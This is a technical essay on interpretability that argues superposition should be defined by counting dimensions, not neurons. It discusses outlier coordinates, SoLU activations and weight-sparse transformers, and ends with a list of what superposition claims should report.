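Outlier coordinates make the residual stream's axes privileged in the observed sense, but the kurtosis test doesn't measure superposition. For example, a 1,280-dimensional stream could have one feature that lies along the first axis and often has a very large value, and another 10,000 features with random directions in the remaining 1,279 dimensions. When the first feature is active, the kurtosis is far above 3, yet the stream has almost eight features per dimension.

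A different stream could have 1,280 features in orthogonal directions unrelated to the axes. Its kurtosis would be about 3, even though it has no more features than dimensions. Kurtosis therefore doesn't show whether n is greater than m.

We can learn little about most features from outliers, even in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied. At most about 5 percent of its coordinates had outliers in a typical layer. If 60 outlier coordinates were each dedicated to a single feature, the other features could still be in superposition in the remaining 1,220 dimensions. Massive activations account for even less of the space. When several coordinates always become large together in fixed proportions, they can represent a single feature whose direction happens to use only those coordinates.

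Outliers can still distort measurements of overlap based on activations. Suppose two tokens both have the value 20 in the same coordinate, while their other 1,279 coordinates are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The cosine between their activations is about 0.24, and it would be about 0.89 if the shared value were 100. Rotating the stream can keep the kurtosis test from detecting the outlier, but it doesn't change these cosines. To compare the rest of the activations, we have to remove the shared direction.

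## Whether the definition should mention neurons

Whether superposition is defined by counting neurons or dimensions determines which parts of a transformer can be in superposition, even though the two counts are always equal in an MLP hidden layer. The choice also affects what researchers can conclude when a change to a model makes its neurons easier to interpret.

### The case for neurons

One argument for mentioning neurons is that the superposition hypothesis was meant to explain an observation about them. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses "polysemanticity" for the observation that neurons respond to unrelated features, and "superposition" for a proposed explanation, that networks have more features than neurons. A definition that doesn't mention neurons might seem to lose its connection to that observation.

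However, superposition can explain why some neurons respond to several features even if its definition counts dimensions and doesn't mention neurons. If a hidden layer has more features than dimensions, and each neuron is one dimension, then some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

The idea also has roots outside the study of neurons. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and co-authors suggested that word embeddings, which have no neurons, store the several meanings of an ambiguous word in superposition. Shi and colleagues explain that Arora's team proved that, under a statistical model of text, the word's vector is approximately a sum of vectors for its meanings, weighted by how common each meaning is.

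Researchers now use superposition to explain other things too, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 study by Stevinson and co-authors of a classifier that embeds an input x as h = Ex and gives class i the score w_i · h. The small change to x that most favours class a over class b points along E^T(w_a − w_b). If we rotate the embedding by Q, then E becomes QE and each w_i becomes Qw_i, but

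(QE)^T (Qw_a − Qw_b) = E^T (w_a − w_b)

so the best attack is the same. In one synthetic experiment, the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The learned directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The coordinates of h are arbitrary, so a definition based on neurons would not apply to this network.

Another argument for mentioning neurons is that an MLP applies its non-linearity to each neuron separately. The angle between a feature and the neuron axes therefore affects what the layer can compute, as we saw when a ReLU destroyed information about two orthogonal features. This is a good reason to describe how features align with neurons, but not to define superposition by counting neurons, because the number of neurons doesn't depend on this angle.

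Neurons are the scarce resource in theories of computation in superposition, which could be a reason to define superposition by the number of neurons. But those theories concern layers in which each neuron is also a dimension, so their results mean the same thing if we count dimensions instead. Attention also computes non-linearly without neurons, by applying a softmax to the inner products of queries and keys.

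Neurons do have a practical advantage, because anyone can record a neuron's value, whereas researchers have to infer feature directions. But researchers also have to infer what a neuron represents, and they don't always agree. In the *Softmax Linear Units* experiments, one of three evaluators found about 20 percent of the neurons in ordinary models interpretable, while the other two found about 40 percent.

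Applying the neuron-count definition also requires a list of features, because it compares the number of features with the number of neurons. Showing that a single neuron is polysemantic requires only two unrelated features that activate it. Researchers can therefore report polysemanticity before they know whether superposition is the cause.

### The case against neurons

Taken literally, defining superposition as "more features than neurons" excludes embeddings and the residual stream. Yet Elhage and colleagues expect the pressure for superposition to be even stronger in those spaces, because no activation function encourages features to align with the axes.

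We could extend the definition to other components. The summary of *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, for example, adds the number or dimension of attention heads. But such a list needs a new entry for every part of a network, and the entry for the residual stream would have to count its coordinates, which is the same as giving its dimension.

Alternatively, we could accept the exclusion and use a different term for superposition in the residual stream, such as Nanda's "bottleneck superposition". This would work, but Nanda defines both of his kinds of superposition by counting dimensions, so what they have in common still doesn't depend on neurons.

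A second objection to mentioning neurons in the definition is that it makes it easy to confuse a rotated representation with a crowded one. Chan imagines a model of width 10,000 in a world with 10 million features. If the model represents only ten of them, at angles to the neuron axes, every neuron could respond to several features, but a rotation could give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this if the model represents a million features, although the neurons may look just as mixed.

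Someone who counted the features correctly would not make this mistake, because ten features are fewer than 10,000 neurons. The confusion comes from the alignment usage rather than the neuron count. But researchers usually see mixed neurons long before they can count the features, and a definition that mentions neurons makes it easier to confuse mixed neurons with superposition.

The strongest objection to testing for superposition with individual coordinates is that the result can change when the model is rotated, even though the network still computes the same function. A residual coordinate that responded to one feature may respond to several in the rotated copy.

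This objection doesn't apply to an MLP hidden layer, whose axes are part of the architecture. Definitions that don't mention neurons also depend on choices, since overlap depends on the inner product and every count depends on the list of features. Mentioning neurons removes neither choice, because comparing the number of features with the number of neurons requires the same list, and comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions already requires no inner product.

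### Separating superposition from alignment

*Toy Models of Superposition* already contains a compromise. In it, Elhage and colleagues list four properties of a representation, each meant to be stricter than the one before:

1. It is decomposable if we can describe it using features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features.
2. It is linear if each feature has a direction.
3. It is not in superposition if the Gram matrix W^T W is invertible.
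4. It is basis-aligned if every feature direction is a basis vector.

"Toy Models of Superposition" treats decomposability as the most important of its four properties because it makes a large representation manageable. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, but if the representation is decomposable, we only have to understand the ten features. The paper's hypothesis is that decomposability and linearity are widespread, while non-superposition and basis alignment hold only sometimes.

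The list is less of a ladder than it looks, however. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each of the six possible pairs of neurons represents one feature, with a weight of 0.71 on both. Six features in four dimensions must be in superposition. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the same scheme gives 499,500 features, each of which uses only two neurons. By their definition, this layer is partially basis-aligned, because every feature direction is sparse, yet it has about 500 features per dimension. (A decoder could recover them only if very few were present at once.)

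Aligning every feature with a basis vector doesn't strictly rule out superposition. If two features both have the direction (1, 0), each is aligned with a basis vector, but their Gram matrix is not invertible. Elhage and colleagues presumably meant each feature to have a different basis vector.

It is clearer to ask separately whether the features are in superposition and, if the space has a privileged basis, how closely they align with its axes. A rotation can fix poor alignment but not superposition.

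A researcher who studies neurons may care about alignment and superposition together, because every neuron has a single feature only if the layer is aligned and free of superposition. Separate answers to the two questions are still more useful to this researcher, who can work out from them whether any neurons are mixed. Someone who knows only that the neurons are mixed can't tell which problem to solve.

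### Do cleaner neurons mean less superposition?

If researchers change a model and its neurons become easier to interpret, whether the model now has less superposition depends on the definition. Under the alignment usage, it does, almost by definition. Under either counting definition, a layer of fixed width has less superposition only if it represents fewer features. The neurons could also have become easier to interpret because the features turned towards the axes, or because some features became too weak for the researchers to notice.

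The conclusion is safer if the layer has also become wider. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Kong and co-authors split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. On logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and the networks more accurate. If the number of features stayed the same, there must have been fewer per neuron. Splitting the connections at random worked about as well, so the extra neurons may matter more than how the connections are divided among them.

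### SoLU

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to reduce superposition by changing the activation function. The softmax of a list of numbers is a list of positive weights that add up to 1, in which larger numbers get much larger weights. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its weight:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

SoLU favours features that use a single neuron. It barely changes (4, 0, 0, 0), which becomes (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but it reduces (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size.

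SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models that used it performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function removed this penalty. In models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model with the extra LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

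Evaluators from the research team compared the neurons by looking at the passages of text that activated each one most strongly. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU fell about halfway between, so SoLU may not account for the whole increase. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent. The evaluators judged 60 neurons per model, so the increase is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

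The evaluators looked at the neurons before the LayerNorm, which can restore much of what SoLU suppresses. Compare the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). After SoLU, the first neuron has the value 3.79 for one and 0.37 for the other, a ratio of ten to one. After a LayerNorm without learned gains, the activations are

(1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1)

and the ratio is only 1.73. A feature spread over two neurons can look negligible before the LayerNorm and still have a large effect on the next layer.

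The LayerNorm also cancels the softmax's denominator, which divides every neuron's value by the same number. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would therefore compute the same function if each neuron used x e^x instead of SoLU. But the passages that activate a neuron most strongly could differ.

Even in a layer with a privileged basis, a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on where we measure it. Suppose a layer's four neurons receive the inputs (3, 3, 0, 0) on one passage and (2.5, 0, 0, 0) on another. With SoLU, the first neuron's values are 1.43 and 2.01, so it responds more strongly to the second passage. With x e^x, they are 60.3 and 30.5, so it responds more strongly to the first.

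The researchers suspected that SoLU had hidden some features rather than removed them. To check, they compared activations of all strengths before and after the LayerNorm. One seemingly interpretable neuron responded to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among the weaker activations, unrelated examples were strikingly more common after the LayerNorm than before it, though the sorting was informal and not blinded.

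They also took the models' performance as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread over many neurons, and recovered when the LayerNorm let those features through again. But they had originally added the LayerNorm because they thought it might help with activation scale and training, and those benefits could also explain some of the recovery.

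In a later note, the researchers became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. A neuron's strongest activations may be a poor guide to the rest, particularly in a model designed to make strong activations easy to interpret.

The results support a claim about alignment, that SoLU makes some features dominate individual neurons. They don't show less superposition under either counting definition, because the number of neurons stayed the same and nobody counted the features. To test whether SoLU reduces superposition, researchers would have to estimate both models' features after the LayerNorm and compare how many a decoder can recover with the same accuracy. Since the two kinds of model perform equally well, we have no strong reason to expect SoLU models to represent fewer features.

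### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, limits a model's weights instead. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and all were trained on Python code.

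The researchers also limited the activations. Whenever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, a function usually kept the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This gives the residual stream a privileged basis. For example, a function that keeps the larger of two coordinates changes (3, 4) to (0, 4), but if we first rotate the axes so that the same vector is (5, 0), the function leaves it unchanged.

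In these models, unlike in an ordinary transformer, it therefore makes sense to ask what a single residual coordinate represents. If the definition mentioned neurons, we would have to decide whether such coordinates count as neurons, though the number of dimensions is the same either way.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

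The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, and two of its neurons have clear meanings. One is positive for both kinds of opening mark, so the researchers call it a quote detector. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so they call it a quote type classifier.

We could instead choose "double mark" and "single mark" as the features, with values f_1 and f_2. If both marks affect the neurons equally, the neurons' values are f_1 + f_2 and f_1 − f_2. This is the rotated pair again, so both neurons are polysemantic without any superposition.

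Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Making the models larger improves the trade-off between small circuits and capability, but the researchers have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

Lost superposition may explain some of this inefficiency. Other causes are that current hardware handles scattered zeros poorly and that the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

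There is some reason to think weight-sparse models do have less superposition. Researchers can make them wider without adding non-zero weights, which leaves more dimensions for the same features. The models' vocabulary also has only 2,048 tokens, so in most of them every token could have its own residual coordinate.

However, in the more complex tasks, the researchers still found concepts spread over several components that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that the models may need to be far wider.

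Simplifying a circuit can also hide superposition. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two attention layers wrote to the same residual coordinate. The researchers removed one layer and scaled up the other's contribution to compensate. This would have hidden any second feature that the removed layer carried, so they checked for one by replacing the removed layer's contribution with a linear function of the other layer's. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. Most of the contribution was therefore redundant, at least as measured by the loss.

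A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. But a weight connects one particular coordinate to another and would generally change if we rotated either space, so this finding is also evidence about alignment. The paper notes that the same weight can have different roles in different circuits.

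The small circuits show that the features used in these tasks depend on few coordinates, but not how many features the model represents across all the code it was trained on. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. Some of the components the researchers checked kept a single meaning across the training data, but others did not.

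To test the counting definitions, researchers would have to estimate the features used across the whole training set and compare the number per dimension in sparse and dense models. The OpenAI team has built a tool that could help, a sparse model trained together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When the team changed the sparse model's coordinate for quotation type and translated the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

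A bridge maps each coordinate of the sparse model to a direction in the dense model. Researchers could measure how much those directions overlap and how accurately a decoder recovers the coordinates' values. This would test for superposition in the dense model without first determining whether each of its neurons represents a single feature.

### What to report

A paper that claims to have found superposition should state five things:

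- The space, including the exact point in the network. In a SoLU model, measurements before and after the LayerNorm can give different results.
- The feature list, and how the researchers chose or estimated it.
- The inner product, if the claim is about overlap. A claim that only compares the number of features with the number of dimensions doesn't need one.
- The decoder, or the class of decoders allowed.
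- The tolerance, together with the measure of accuracy and the inputs used to calculate it. Shi and colleagues also recommend fixing the distribution of the features.

If the claim is also about neurons, the paper should say separately how closely the features follow the neuron axes.

Such a statement can be short. For example, with word occurrences as the features and the usual inner product, linear and non-linear decoders together recover about 5.7 overlapping features per dimension, with an R² of at least 0.5, from the 800-dimensional network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages. A stricter tolerance could only lower this figure.
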